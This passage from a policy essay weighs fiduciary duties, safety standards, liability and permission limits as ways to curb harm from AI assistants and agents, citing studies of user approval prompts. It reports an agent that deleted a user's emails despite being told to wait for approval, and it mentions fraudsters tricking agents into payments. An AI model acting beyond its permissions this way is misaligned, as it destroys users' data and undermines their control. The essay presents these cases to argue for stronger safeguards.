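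A duty of loyalty also wouldn't prevent harms that happen because the system isn't capable enough, such as a missed stroke. Fiduciaries usually owe a duty of care as well, and that would matter much more when people ask about symptoms.

### Safety standards

Kettle manufacturers have to make the risk of electrocution very small, so nobody asks buyers to consent to a serious one. A regulator could similarly require an AI assistant to pass a test before it answers questions about symptoms. This would protect children, people who never read notices and, in some cases, third parties.

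Since a general assistant has no single task to test, regulators could set standards only for its most dangerous common uses.

A single limit may also harm people with poor alternatives. Suppose a regulator bans assistants that miss more than 5 in 100 dangerous cases of dizziness. Ours misses 6, so it would be banned. That might help people who can easily see a doctor, but people with no doctor, who would ignore 30 in 100 of those cases if left to guess, would be worse off.

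Who writes the standards matters too. Genasci Smith and colleagues complain that industry designed the protocols connecting agents to other services mainly for interoperability. The most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol, still treats authorisation as optional.

### Liability

If companies had to pay for the harm their assistants caused, they would have a reason to prevent even the harms that no notice mentions. An injured user would also get some compensation, which a warning can't give her.

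However, she might struggle to prove what happened. Agents often log in with the user's own credentials, so the bank can't tell the agent from the user. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If several companies contributed to the agent, each could blame another. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions proposals to shift the burden of proof to companies or to hold them liable without proof of fault, but also warns that liability might lead them to discard logs.

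Many losses are too small to sue over. If a shopping agent costs each of a million buyers an extra $15, the total is $15 million, but no individual has much reason to hire a lawyer, and most will never notice. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies not only to face lawsuits but also to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* examines who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into making a payment, and concludes that regulation hasn't caught up. If the bank, the AI company and the user could all have prevented the loss, it seems reasonable to put most of it on whichever of the two companies could have done so more cheaply, since users can do little about a trick they never see.

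### Limits on what an agent may do

A spending cap works even if the user misunderstands the notice and the company's tests are wrong, but the software has to enforce it, because an agent can fail to follow instructions. In February 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway. It couldn't have made that mistake if it had lacked permission to delete emails.

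Limits that depend on users' approval are weaker than they look. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never".

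The rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than asking about every action did, and about 14 points fewer than automatic review by an AI model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. People had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules. Some may have welcomed the extra help, and no real money was at stake, but the result is discouraging for anyone who expects approval prompts to keep an agent within its instructions.

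People also get tired of approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking them first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a lasting preference. It would be better to save prompts for a few serious actions and set firm limits on the rest by default.

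Those limits can block payments the user needs, since an assistant that can't add a payee can't pay an unexpected plumber's bill while the user is abroad. Whoever sets the limits may also have a conflict of interest. Albu reports that US banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A ban on outside agents protects customers from fraud but also helps banks keep cheap deposits. When a bank tells customers the ban is for their safety, they should know that it also benefits the bank.
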